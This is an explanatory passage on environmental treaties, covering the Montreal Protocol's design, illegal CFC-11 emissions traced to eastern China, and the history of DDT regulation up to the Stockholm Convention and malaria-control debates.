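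Governments could move this quickly because the treaty lets members tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote. Such a change, called an adjustment, binds every member. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Expert panels report regularly on the science and the available substitutes, which gave members repeated occasions to consider adjustments.

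The treaty limits both production and consumption, and it defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Officials could therefore check a few dozen factories and customs records without inspecting millions of refrigerators.

Developing countries got the later timetable if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of controlled substances per person a year, the threshold given in the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). China and India still stayed out, objecting that rich countries had caused the problem and would now sell them the expensive solution. The Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching, addressed much of that objection. For example, a factory that needs $3 million of new machinery to make foam without CFCs can apply to the fund for that amount. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

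After the phase-out date, a government could ask the other members for an essential-use exemption. It had to show that the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and that no feasible substitute existed. Asthma inhalers were the main case. Members granted exemptions for limited periods, which gave inhaler makers a reason to keep working on new propellants.

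### Why trade limits made joining the better choice

A country that stays out of an environmental treaty benefits from other countries' cuts without making its own. The Montreal Protocol addressed this by restricting trade with non-members. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members, and later they also stopped exporting CFCs to them and buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that these restrictions changed countries' incentives.

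Suppose a country is deciding whether to join a treaty with ten others. Joining costs it 5, after subtracting the benefit from its own cuts. Each other member's cuts are worth 1 to it, whether it joins or not. If the treaty limits trade between members and non-members, the country also loses 1 for every country in the opposite group.

| Other countries in the treaty | Join, no trade limits | Stay out, no trade limits | Join, trade limits | Stay out, trade limits |
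|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | −15 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Without trade limits, staying out always yields 5 more than joining, so nobody joins and everyone gets 0, although each would get 5 if all joined. Trade limits make joining the better choice once eight others have joined. This is an example of Arthur's increasing returns favouring a phase-out, since each new member makes joining more attractive to the next.

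Trade limits also make it worse to be an early member, as the top row shows. To address this, the treaty was to take effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. That way, no country had to cut itself off from most of the market by going first.

It is hard to tell how much the trade limits contributed to the treaty's universal membership. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and air-conditioned cars, had good reason to fear the limits and joined in 1992. But China and India did not join until they were offered money, and substitutes were getting cheaper at the same time. The limits probably mattered most for middle-sized exporters.

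### The American cost-benefit estimate

The United States may have faced no dilemma. In a 1987 draft, the EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, in 1985 dollars. If the United States made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still be $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost.

Nearly all the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths, many of them among people not yet born, so the total depends heavily on how the EPA valued a life and how far into the future it counted deaths prevented. But even if the agency overstated the treaty's benefits a hundredfold, they would still be about $36 billion, more than the cost.

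In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares these figures with estimates that the 1997 Kyoto climate treaty would have cost the United States about $325 billion and yielded it about $12 billion in benefits. He concludes that the country led on ozone but rejected Kyoto mainly because of its own costs and benefits under each treaty.

This fits both outcomes, but two cases cannot establish much, and American negotiators were already proposing deep cuts in late 1986, before the estimate existed. The analysis was more useful for defending that position in 1987, when some of President Reagan's officials wanted to weaken it. The press reported that his interior secretary, Donald Hodel, favoured hats and sunglasses instead. A similar calculation by the White House's own economists helped to defeat these officials.

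### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the 1970s it promised in advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. Meanwhile it campaigned against regulation, and in the early 1980s it cut back its research on substitutes. In September 1986 it announced its support for an international limit on CFCs. But when three senators reminded its chairman, Richard Heckert, of the promise, he replied on 4 March 1988 that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts.

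On 15 March a panel of more than a hundred scientists convened by NASA reported that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, and that ozone had also thinned over the populated latitudes of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

DuPont may have followed the science, as it had promised. Or it may have expected to profit, as James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997). CFCs had become a cheap commodity that many firms could make. Only a few firms had the laboratories to develop replacements, which they could patent and sell for several times the price. A worldwide ban would move the whole market to those firms. DuPont could also take the risk because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

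The timing suggests that scientific evidence, rather than the profitability of substitutes, prompted DuPont's announcement in March 1988. The evidence changed in the twenty days between the company's refusal and its announcement, but the profitability of substitutes did not. DuPont would also have had little reason to neglect its research on substitutes or resist further cuts for so long if it had been counting on a ban. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) rejects the popular story that the company already had a replacement.

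But scientific evidence explains DuPont's 1986 shift less well, because nobody yet knew what had caused the ozone hole. By then DuPont faced the prospect of American rules that would bind it but not its European competitors, so a treaty looked better. Oil refiners had reasoned in much the same way about lead in 1982. Profit probably made the 1988 decision easier, and it certainly influenced what DuPont wanted to sell next.

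### From HCFCs to HFCs, and the Kigali Amendment

Many users replaced CFCs without buying another fluorine compound. Electronics companies found that they could clean circuit boards with water, or solder them in a way that made cleaning unnecessary. In refrigeration and air conditioning, however, the chemical companies promoted hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). These contain hydrogen, which lets most of the gas break down before it reaches the stratosphere. HCFC-22 does about a twentieth as much damage to ozone as the same weight of CFC-11. But HCFCs still contain chlorine, so governments scheduled them for phase-out too. That phase-out is now in its last stages (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working Group*, 2026).

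Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine, but they warm the climate. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in car air conditioners, causes about 1,400 times as much warming as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the world's use of HFCs was growing by 10–15% a year by 2016, largely because they were replacing CFCs and HCFCs.

Replacing CFC-12 with HFC-134a was a regrettable substitution, though a mild one, because CFC-12 traps several times more heat and also destroys ozone. Scientists knew in the 1980s that HFCs trap heat, but the treaty dealt only with ozone. The substitution was partly avoidable. In the early 1990s Greenpeace worked with an East German manufacturer on a refrigerator that ran on hydrocarbons, and most European makers of household refrigerators later adopted hydrocarbons too. These gases are flammable, however, which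 makes them harder to use in large air-conditioning systems.

On 15 October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, governments meeting in Rwanda's capital agreed to the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. They were the first group of chemicals in the treaty that do not deplete ozone. Developed countries must reduce HFCs by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries must reduce them by 80% by 2045, and a smaller group, including India, by 85% by 2047. The amendment is a phase-down rather than a phase-out because no country has to reach zero.

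By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Secretariat expects full compliance to avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100.

At their November 2026 meeting, governments agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, down from a record $965 million for the previous three years, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat notes that $335 million of the new budget was unspent money carried over. Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil’s HVACR sector* (2026) reports that the treaty's technical panel had estimated a need of $1.28–1.75 billion. The meeting also discussed HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that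 forms as a by-product of making HCFC-22. Air measurements imply emissions that don't match what countries report, but members agreed only to ask for more analysis and encourage voluntary data sharing.

The next substitutes already have critics. Some newer refrigerants with little direct effect on the climate break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water. According to the Ozone Secretariat's record of a July 2026 meeting, members of the technical panel told governments that two American states had adopted broad definitions of PFAS (long-lasting fluorine compounds) that could affect these replacements.

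### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, by its Secretariat's count. The atmosphere responds much more slowly. The amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen only about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

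WMO and UNEP publish a joint scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 edition, the latest to appear in full, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if governments keep their current policies. The complete 2026 edition is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

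One year's hole reveals little about this trend. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992. WMO (2026) calculates that the missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, against an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area in 48 years of monitoring. Scientists at NOAA and NASA attribute its size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex (CIRES, *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record*, 2026). NASA ozone researcher Paul Newman estimates that it would have been 1–2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000 (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). It covered 10.5 million square miles on its largest day, so the treaty's effect on its area is real but still modest.

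The ozone layer could recover later than projected. Old foams and refrigerators still hold CFCs, and some factories have made more illegally. The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, on the assumption that very little escapes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that rising leaks from this use, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

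## CFCs after the ban: old foams, old refrigerators and illegal CFC-11

Governments have reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006, and the Montreal Protocol banned it everywhere from 2010. But gas made in earlier decades is still escaping. Spray cans released their CFCs within about a year of sale, whereas insulating foam keeps them for decades. Builders used foam made with CFC-11 in roofs and walls, and appliance makers used it in refrigerator cabinets. *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a typical foam board loses 6% of its CFC-11 during manufacture and 1% a year in use. Much of the rest can escape when someone breaks up the board.

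### How researchers estimate a bank

Researchers can't directly measure the CFCs left inside millions of walls, so they have to estimate the amount. One way is to start from production records, divide each year's sales among foams, spray cans and cooling equipment, assume a lifetime and leak rate for each product, and add up what should be left. Another is to subtract total emissions, estimated from air measurements, from total production.

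In 2016 the atmosphere contained about 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11, or roughly 5.2 million tonnes. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a molecule lasts 57.5 years on average. At that rate sunlight destroys about 90,000 tonnes a year, enough to lower the concentration by 4 parts per trillion. If the concentration falls by only 1 part per trillion in a year, or 23,000 tonnes, emissions must have replaced the other 67,000 tonnes. With the 52-year lifetime that Liu and colleagues use, emissions would be 77,000 tonnes.

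Published estimates of the remaining CFC-11 bank differ by a factor of two or more. Montzka and colleagues cite 1.42 million tonnes for 2008. A later paper by the same team gives 1–2 million tonnes for about 2020. Liu and colleagues estimate 1.04 million tonnes (0.72–1.25 million) in 2015 and 0.68 million (0.35–0.95 million) in 2025.

Estimates of the bank, the CFCs still held in old products, differ partly because researchers have assumed lifetimes of 25, 50 and 75 years for the same kinds of building foam. They also disagree about how much gas escapes when a product is scrapped, with estimates from 20% to 100%. Subtracting emissions from production is also error-prone, because the bank is a small difference between two large numbers. If factories had made 9 million tonnes and 7.5 million had escaped, the bank would be 1.5 million tonnes. A 5% error in the emissions would then change that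 figure by 375,000 tonnes, or a quarter.

### The slowdown after 2012

NOAA measures CFC-11 at remote sites, where local pollution has little effect. Between 2002 and 2012 the concentration fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year. The decline slowed to 1.0 part per trillion a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017, although scientists had expected it to speed up as production ended and the foams lost their gas. Montzka and colleagues calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, or about a quarter.

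A change in the winds could also have slowed the fall in CFC-11 by carrying less of it up to the heights where sunlight destroys it. The team tested this by running two atmospheric models with recorded weather, and concluded that winds might account for up to half of the apparent rise in emissions. Winds did not explain why the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%. New emissions in the north would cause such growth, and the difference did not grow in the models when the team held emissions constant.

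Air samples from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii also gave a clue to the source. After 2012, autumn samples that were high in CFC-11 tended to be high in other industrial gases too, a pattern absent in earlier years. Weather records showed that this air had passed over eastern Asia.

Old foam seemed an unlikely source of the extra CFC-11. Demolition should release the gas gradually, and first in the rich countries that installed most of the foam in the 1970s. American emissions, however, were falling. For existing foam and equipment to supply all the gas, the share escaping each year would have had to double in fifteen years. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

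### Tracing the gas to Shandong and Hebei

Hawaii is too far from Asia for measurements there to locate a source precisely. Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues used two closer stations, Gosan on South Korea's Jeju Island and Hateruma in southern Japan. Both recorded brief spikes in CFC-11 when polluted air passed over, and the spikes had grown since 2013. The researchers used weather data to simulate how the pollution had travelled, then worked out which pattern of emissions best matched the measurements.

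Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* (2019) reports that eastern China's CFC-11 emissions rose from an estimated 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to 13,400 in 2014–2017, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for about 40–60% of the global increase, estimated at 11,000–17,000 tonnes a year. The percentage range is wide mainly because the global figure was uncertain. An update two years later put the increase in eastern China at 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 4,000.

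Air measurements could not identify the factories. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group based in Washington and London, sent undercover investigators to Chinese foam makers in 2018 and found that some were still using CFC-11. *The New York Times* reported similar findings. Neither investigation could determine how much gas was involved. *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*, written for Dialogue Earth by members of the research team, repeats a possible motive from these reports. Supplies of HCFCs, the first substitutes, were restricted from 2013, and some foam makers may have gone back to CFC-11 instead of moving to the next substitute.

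### The crackdown and the fall in emissions

China promised to crack down on illegal production but denied that it was the main source of the rise, CHEManager reports. Its inspectors visited 1,172 makers of polyether, a foam ingredient, and found ten that had used some CFC-11. They seized 29.9 tonnes of the gas, less than half a percent of the extra 7,000 tonnes that eastern China seemed to be emitting each year. The authorities also reported arrests and the demolition of production equipment, according to the University of Bristol.

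Two papers published together in February 2021 showed that emissions had fallen. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) estimated global emissions by combining NOAA's measurements with those of a second, independent network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), and used two atmospheric models to correct for changes in the winds. Park's team repeated the regional analysis with data from Gosan and Hateruma. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) summarizes both results.

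| Period | Global emissions, thousand tonnes a year | Eastern China, thousand tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2018 (eastern China: 2014–2017) | 69 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, between 2018 and 2019. This drop is known more precisely than either year's total. The totals have large margins of error, mostly because the lifetime of CFC-11 is uncertain, but an error in the lifetime would push every year's estimate up or down together. Eastern China accounted for 60% of the global decline, give or take 30 percentage points.

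Emissions of two other gases provided further evidence of illegal production. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce CFC-12 alongside it. Eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 were higher than expected after 2013, then fell a year or two before its CFC-11 emissions did. This is consistent with production stopping first while newly made foam continued to leak CFC-11.

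That foam added to the bank, but nobody knows by how much. The amount depends on what share of the gas escapes while factories make it and blow the foam. Suppose these immediate emissions total 10,000 tonnes. If 20% of the gas escapes, the factories produced 50,000 tonnes, and 40,000 remain in the foam. If 60% escapes, they produced about 17,000 tonnes, and about 7,000 remain. NOAA's best estimate is that eastern China's bank had grown by 75,000 tonnes by 2019, with a range of 46,000 to 112,000 tonnes. The range for worldwide growth is 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes.

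The worldwide range is so wide partly because researchers do not know what emissions would have been without the illegal gas. Montzka and colleagues put the excess in 2014–2018 at 17,000–37,000 tonnes a year. Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions*, estimated lifetimes and banks together and put the excess at about 23,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2016. A 2019 UN technical assessment implies a much larger excess. According to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*, the assessment put expected leakage from old products about two thirds below the emissions observed in 2019.

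### How much could have come from old foam

Liu and colleagues think that earlier researchers underestimated the banks' contribution. Their material-flow model follows CFC-11 from manufacture through use to scrapping, region by region. For each product, the share still in use at age t is

share in use = exp(−((t + 0.5)/u)^β)

where u sets the typical lifetime and β sets how closely retirements cluster around it. For building boards worldwide they use average values of u = 50 years and β = 6. About 95% of boards are then still in place after 30 years, 75% after 40, 35% after 50 and 4% after 60. If products retired at random, as in the simple model of installed stock, the amount scrapped each year would start falling as soon as production stopped. With clustered retirement it can rise decades later, when the foam from the peak years comes out of buildings. Refrigerators retire sooner, and they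 make up more of China's foam bank than of America's or Europe's.

The researchers ran the model 10,000 times with different lifetimes and leak rates. Assuming no illegal production, it gave global emissions of 43,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018 (range 26,000 to 56,000). For China, the estimate rose from 8,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to 11,000 in 2014–2018. Their middle scenario adds 135,000 tonnes of illegal production between 2013 and 2018, well below the 320,000–700,000 tonnes estimated by the treaty's technical panel. They consider the panel's larger figures less plausible, partly because Chinese inspectors found so little. The inspections are weak evidence, since they came after the findings were public and users had had time to stop.

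Old foam can explain CFC-11 emissions in places where nobody has found illegal production. Researchers have measured raised emissions in one such area, covering Belgium, the southern Netherlands and neighbouring parts of France and Germany. Banks, the CFC-11 still held in old products, could even account for all global emissions. Liu and colleagues estimate that the products discarded each year in 2014–2018 contained up to 65,000 tonnes, and that products in use leaked another 13,000 tonnes a year. If nearly all the gas in discarded products escaped, annual emissions would exceed the 69,000 tonnes inferred from air measurements.

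The timing is much harder to explain by emissions from old foam. Demolition and scrapping did not suddenly drop in 2019, but emissions fell by about a quarter in one year, just after the crackdown. Liu and colleagues' estimate for China, however, falls only from 11,000 tonnes in 2017 to 10,000 in 2019. They cite another study based on air measurements, by Yi and colleagues, that also found a milder fall for China as a whole, from 13,900 to 10,900 tonnes. But old foam would not explain the matching rise and fall in carbon tetrachloride. Banks probably supplied most of the CFC-11 emitted in these years, while illegal production caused most of the temporary rise. If Liu and colleagues are right about the banks, illegal production was smaller than the technical panel thought and left less extra CFC-11 in new foam.

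### Gaps in the monitoring network

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their own production, and those reports did not show the new CFC-11. Officials knew where the large factories were, but the technical panel thought some of the illegal gas might come from easy-to-miss workshops making as little as 100 tonnes a year. Scientists found the problem because they were measuring the air independently of government reports.

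Detection was slow and depended partly on luck. CFC-11 emissions rose in 2013, but the first paper on the rise appeared in 2018. Emissions fell within about a year of publication, so most of the delay came before the rise was reported. The researchers who traced the source wrote in Dialogue Earth that they could not have done so if it had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south in China, or in India, Russia, South America or most of Africa. Nobody has yet identified where the rest of the increase came from.

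In 2018 the treaty's members asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate the emissions. By early 2021 they were also working to extend air monitoring to more regions, according to Ray Weiss, an AGAGE lead scientist quoted by the University of Bristol.

### Collecting and destroying the banks

The treaty doesn't require anyone to destroy gas already in products. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* describes this as a major gap and estimates that leaks from old CFC equipment and foams could delay the ozone hole's recovery by up to six years. The leaks could also add as much warming as 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. *Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks* (Lickley, Daniel and colleagues, 2022) finds that the banks of stored gas that could damage ozone most include CFC-11, CFC-12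 and the halons in fire extinguishers.

Collecting CFCs usually costs more than destroying them. A recycler can drain a refrigerator's cooling circuit, shred the cabinet in a sealed chamber to catch the gas from its foam, and send the gas to a high-temperature incinerator. Building foam is more expensive to deal with because it is spread over millions of sites and often stuck to brick or roofing.

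Liu and colleagues estimate that CFC-11 emissions between 2025 and 2100 will total about 980,000 tonnes, equivalent to 4.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. A worldwide programme to destroy 85% of the gas in discarded foam would have cut these emissions by about half if it had started in 2025. Starting in 2030, which is now more realistic, would cut them by 42%. In either case, the programme would not reach foam already in landfills.

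They do not estimate the cost, but their figures show how much a programme could reasonably spend. A tonne of CFC-11 has the same warming effect as about 4,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If collecting and destroying it cost $50 a kilogram, preventing its release would cost about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, before counting any benefit to the ozone layer. At $200 a kilogram, it would cost about $42. Even fairly expensive recovery could therefore be worthwhile, but a building's owner pays for it and gets almost none of the benefit.

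The treaty's members have taken only preparatory steps. In December 2022 the Multilateral Fund's executive committee agreed to pay for developing countries' inventories of unwanted substances and their plans to collect and dispose of them. In 2023 the members asked their technical panel to report on managing refrigerants from installation to disposal. The European Union has gone further. Since January 2025, owners and contractors who remove metal-faced insulation panels during renovation or demolition have had to recover any foam that contains ozone-depleting substances, or the gas in it, for destruction or reuse.

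## DDT: banned in farming, still allowed against malaria

Most rich countries stopped farmers from spraying the insecticide DDT in the 1970s and 1980s, and a treaty later extended that ban to most of the world. DDT has a health exemption, so a state-owned company in India still makes it, and health workers spray it inside houses to kill the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Governments have never agreed when this exemption should end, whereas the Montreal Protocol let makers of asthma inhalers use CFCs only until they had other propellants.

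### How DDT kills insects and builds up in birds

A chemist first made DDT (dichlorodiphenyltrichloroethane) in 1874, but nobody knew it killed insects until Paul Müller, of the Swiss company Geigy, tested it in 1939. A nerve cell fires when channels in its membrane open to let in sodium, and it stops when they close. DDT holds the channels open, so the nerves keep firing until the insect goes into spasms and dies. A mosquito can absorb a fatal dose through its feet by resting on a treated wall, and one spraying can work for six months or more.

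Allied armies used DDT against typhus and malaria in the Second World War. Farmers, foresters and householders began using it soon afterwards. American use peaked in 1959 at nearly 80 million pounds, or about 36,000 tonnes.

DDT dissolves in fat much better than in water, and animals get rid of it slowly. Suppose a 200-gram hawk eats 50 grams of small birds a day, and their bodies contain 1 part per million (ppm) of DDT. The hawk takes in 50 micrograms of DDT a day. If it takes 100 days to lose half the DDT in its body, the amount levels off at 50 × 100/ln 2, or about 7,200 micrograms. That is 36 ppm, or 36 times the concentration in its prey. The small birds will already have concentrated the DDT from the insects and worms they ate. Much of the DDT turns into a related compound, DDE, which lasts even longer.

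### Rachel Carson and the chemical industry

In *Silent Spring* (1962), the marine biologist Rachel Carson argued that people were spreading long-lasting poisons over whole landscapes with little idea of the consequences. In one of her examples, people sprayed elm trees, worms ate the fallen leaves, robins ate the worms, and the robins died. She did not ask for an end to all insecticides, and she warned that heavy spraying would breed resistant insects, making the chemicals useless for protecting people from disease.

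The pesticide maker Velsicol threatened Carson's publisher with legal action. Monsanto published a parody in which insects overrun a country that has given up pesticides, and the industry's trade association spent more than $250,000 on its reply. The industry's best argument was that DDT had saved a great many lives and rarely poisoned the people who handled it. Carson's evidence that pesticides caused cancer in people was also weaker than her evidence that they harmed wildlife. But President Kennedy's science advisers largely supported her in May 1963 and recommended that the country eventually stop using persistent pesticides.

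### The eggshell studies

The strongest evidence of harm came from egg collections. The British biologist Derek Ratcliffe had noticed that peregrine falcons were breaking and eating their own eggs. *Decrease in Eggshell Weight in Certain Birds of Prey* (Ratcliffe, 1967) compared nest records from before and after 1950. His fuller study, *Changes attributable to pesticides in egg breakage frequency and eggshell thickness*, reports how much lighter the shells had become for their size.

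| Species | Egg breakages, earlier nests | Egg breakages, later nests | Fall in relative shell weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peregrine | 3 in 109 (1904–50) | 47 in 168 (1951–66) | 19.1% |
| Sparrowhawk | 1 in 24 (1943–50) | 8 in 27 (1951–60) | 17.2% |
| Golden eagle | 2 in 35 (1936–50) | 12 in 48 (1951–63) | 9.9% |

Collectors empty eggs through a small drilled hole, so Ratcliffe could not measure the thickness of most shells without breaking them. As the blog Birds Outside My Window explains, he divided each shell's weight by the egg's length times its breadth, which allows for bigger eggs having heavier shells. In peregrines and sparrowhawks, this index began to drop in 1946–47, just as DDT came into general use. The collectors had gathered these eggs for their own reasons, so nobody could have picked them to support a theory about pesticides.

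*Chlorinated hydrocarbons and eggshell changes in raptorial and fish-eating birds* (Hickey and Anderson, 1968) found that the eggshells of three declining species in the United States had thinned by 19% or more, also starting in 1947. Among herring gull eggs from five states, those with more pesticide residue had thinner shells.

Such a correlation could have had another cause, so researchers fed DDE to captive birds. Stanley Wiemeyer and Richard Porter fed American kestrels a diet containing 10 ppm, and their eggshells were about 10% thinner than the year before. Later work on kestrels found that a given amount of DDE in the egg was associated with the same thinning in captive birds as in wild ones near Ithaca, New York. Bird species differ greatly in their sensitivity to DDE. Chickens and quail laid nearly normal eggs in experiments that defenders of DDT cited, but these results, though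 valid, are poor evidence of how DDE affects falcons.

Birds of prey recovered after the bans. The 48 contiguous American states had 417 known pairs of nesting bald eagles in 1963 and about 9,800 in 2007. Known peregrine pairs rose from 324 in 1975 to at least 1,650 in the United States and Canada by 1999. The bans were only part of the reason, since breeders also released thousands of captive-bred peregrines and the law protected eagles from hunters. In Britain another insecticide, dieldrin, was poisoning adult birds from the mid-1950s, and it probably reduced peregrine numbers more than thin eggshells did. But the eggshells had thinned ten years earlier, so dieldrin cannot have caused that thinning.

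### The American decision of 1972

In January 1971, after a suit by the Environmental Defense Fund, a federal appeals court ordered the EPA to begin cancelling DDT's registrations, the licences required to sell it. The manufacturers demanded a hearing, which ran from August 1971 to March 1972, with 125 witnesses and more than 9,000 pages of testimony. In April the hearing examiner, Edmund Sweeney, ruled in DDT's favour, concluding that it was not a cancer hazard to people, that the registered uses did not harm wild birds or fish, and that farmers still needed it.

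William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's administrator, overruled Sweeney on 14 June 1972. He reasoned that DDT persists, spreads and accumulates, so nobody can control it after spraying, and that farmers had alternatives for most crops. He also took tumours in mice as a sign that DDT might cause cancer in people. Critics have complained ever since that he overruled the man who had heard the witnesses. But Sweeney's finding on birds was hard to defend, because shell measurements and feeding experiments had already provided evidence against it. His conclusion about cancer was more reasonable, because the evidence in humans was weak and is still disputed.

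The law also favoured Ruckelshaus because it required a pesticide's maker to show that the product was safe. In the case of leaded gasoline, Ethyl's critics had spent forty years trying to prove that the product was dangerous. The appeals court upheld Ruckelshaus's order in 1973.

The order ended nearly all use of DDT on crops from 31 December 1972. It exempted public health, quarantine and a few minor crops, and it still allowed manufacturers to export DDT. In 1974 the EPA gave the Forest Service emergency permission to spray it on about 400,000 acres of forest in the Northwest against the tussock moth.

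### Resistance and more poisonous replacements

By 1972, annual DDT use in the United States had already fallen below 12 million pounds, about 85% less than in 1959, and more than four fifths of what remained went to cotton. Growing public concern and earlier restrictions contributed to the decline, as did insect resistance, which scientists had reported in houseflies as early as 1946.

Resistance to DDT can spread quickly through an insect population. If one insect in 100,000 can survive DDT and pass on the trait, and spraying kills 95% of the others in each generation, the ratio of resistant to ordinary insects rises twentyfold per generation. After four generations, resistant insects outnumber the rest by 1.6 to 1. Some insects survive because they have an enzyme that breaks DDT down. Others have altered sodium channels, which also protect them from pyrethroids, a newer class of insecticides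 that attack the same channels.

The ban held partly because it came when DDT was working less well each year and farmers could buy other products. But the main replacement on cotton, methyl parathion, was much more dangerous to handle. It blocks an enzyme that switches off nerve signals in people as well as insects. In tests on rats, a skin dose of about 67 milligrams per kilogram of body weight killed half the animals, compared with roughly 2,500 for DDT. Ruckelshaus delayed his order for six months partly so that officials could train farmers to use methyl parathion. It breaks down much faster than DDT, so it spared the falcons, but farm workers bore more of the risk. Leaving those workers out of a comparison of DDT's benefits and harms would make the ban look better than it was.

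### The Stockholm Convention

National bans could not contain DDT, because it evaporates in warm countries and settles in cold ones. In the Arctic it collected in seals, whales and the people who ate them. In 1995 UNEP's governing council asked for an assessment of twelve persistent pollutants, and governments began negotiating a treaty in 1998. According to Down To Earth's *Pact on pollutants*, environmental groups had wanted a firm end date for DDT but eased that demand during the talks. Malaria specialists had campaigned hard against an end date.

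Governments adopted the Stockholm Convention in May 2001, and it took effect in May 2004. It put DDT in Annex B, the list of restricted substances, and most of the other pesticides it covered in Annex A, the list for elimination. According to GGKP's *Alternatives to POPs, Annex B* (2024), a course produced with UNEP, a country that uses DDT must add its name to a public register, use it only to control disease-carrying insects, follow World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines, and have no "locally safe, effective and affordable alternatives". It must also report its use every three years. The convention's members review whether DDT is still needed at least as often, but the exemption continues unless they act to end it.

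### South Africa's stop and return

South Africa had sprayed houses with DDT since the 1940s. In 1996 its malaria programme switched to pyrethroids, partly because of environmental concerns and partly because residents disliked the stains DDT left on their walls. *Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that DDT had driven out decades earlier, then returned, and researchers found that it was resistant to pyrethroids. Reported malaria cases rose from under 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000.

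South Africa went back to DDT in 2000. In KwaZulu-Natal, the worst-hit province, malaria cases fell from about 42,000 that year to 9,400 in 2001 and 2,300 in 2002. The province also replaced a failing malaria drug with a much better one early in 2001, and a joint programme began spraying houses across the border in Mozambique. DDT clearly helped, because it killed mosquitoes that pyrethroids did not, but nobody can say how much of the fall it caused. Another effective non-pyrethroid insecticide might have done the same, at a higher price.

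### Did banning DDT cause millions of malaria deaths?

A character in Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* (2004) claims that the ban on DDT killed two million people a year, more than 50 million in all. Many commentators have made similar claims. The best argument for them is DDT's early record. In Sri Lanka, malaria cases fell from 2.8 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963, then rose above half a million in 1969 after the government stopped spraying. Just Food reports that the economist Deepak Lal warned India against signing the Stockholm treaty and credited DDT with cutting the country's cases from 75 million in 1951 to 50,000.

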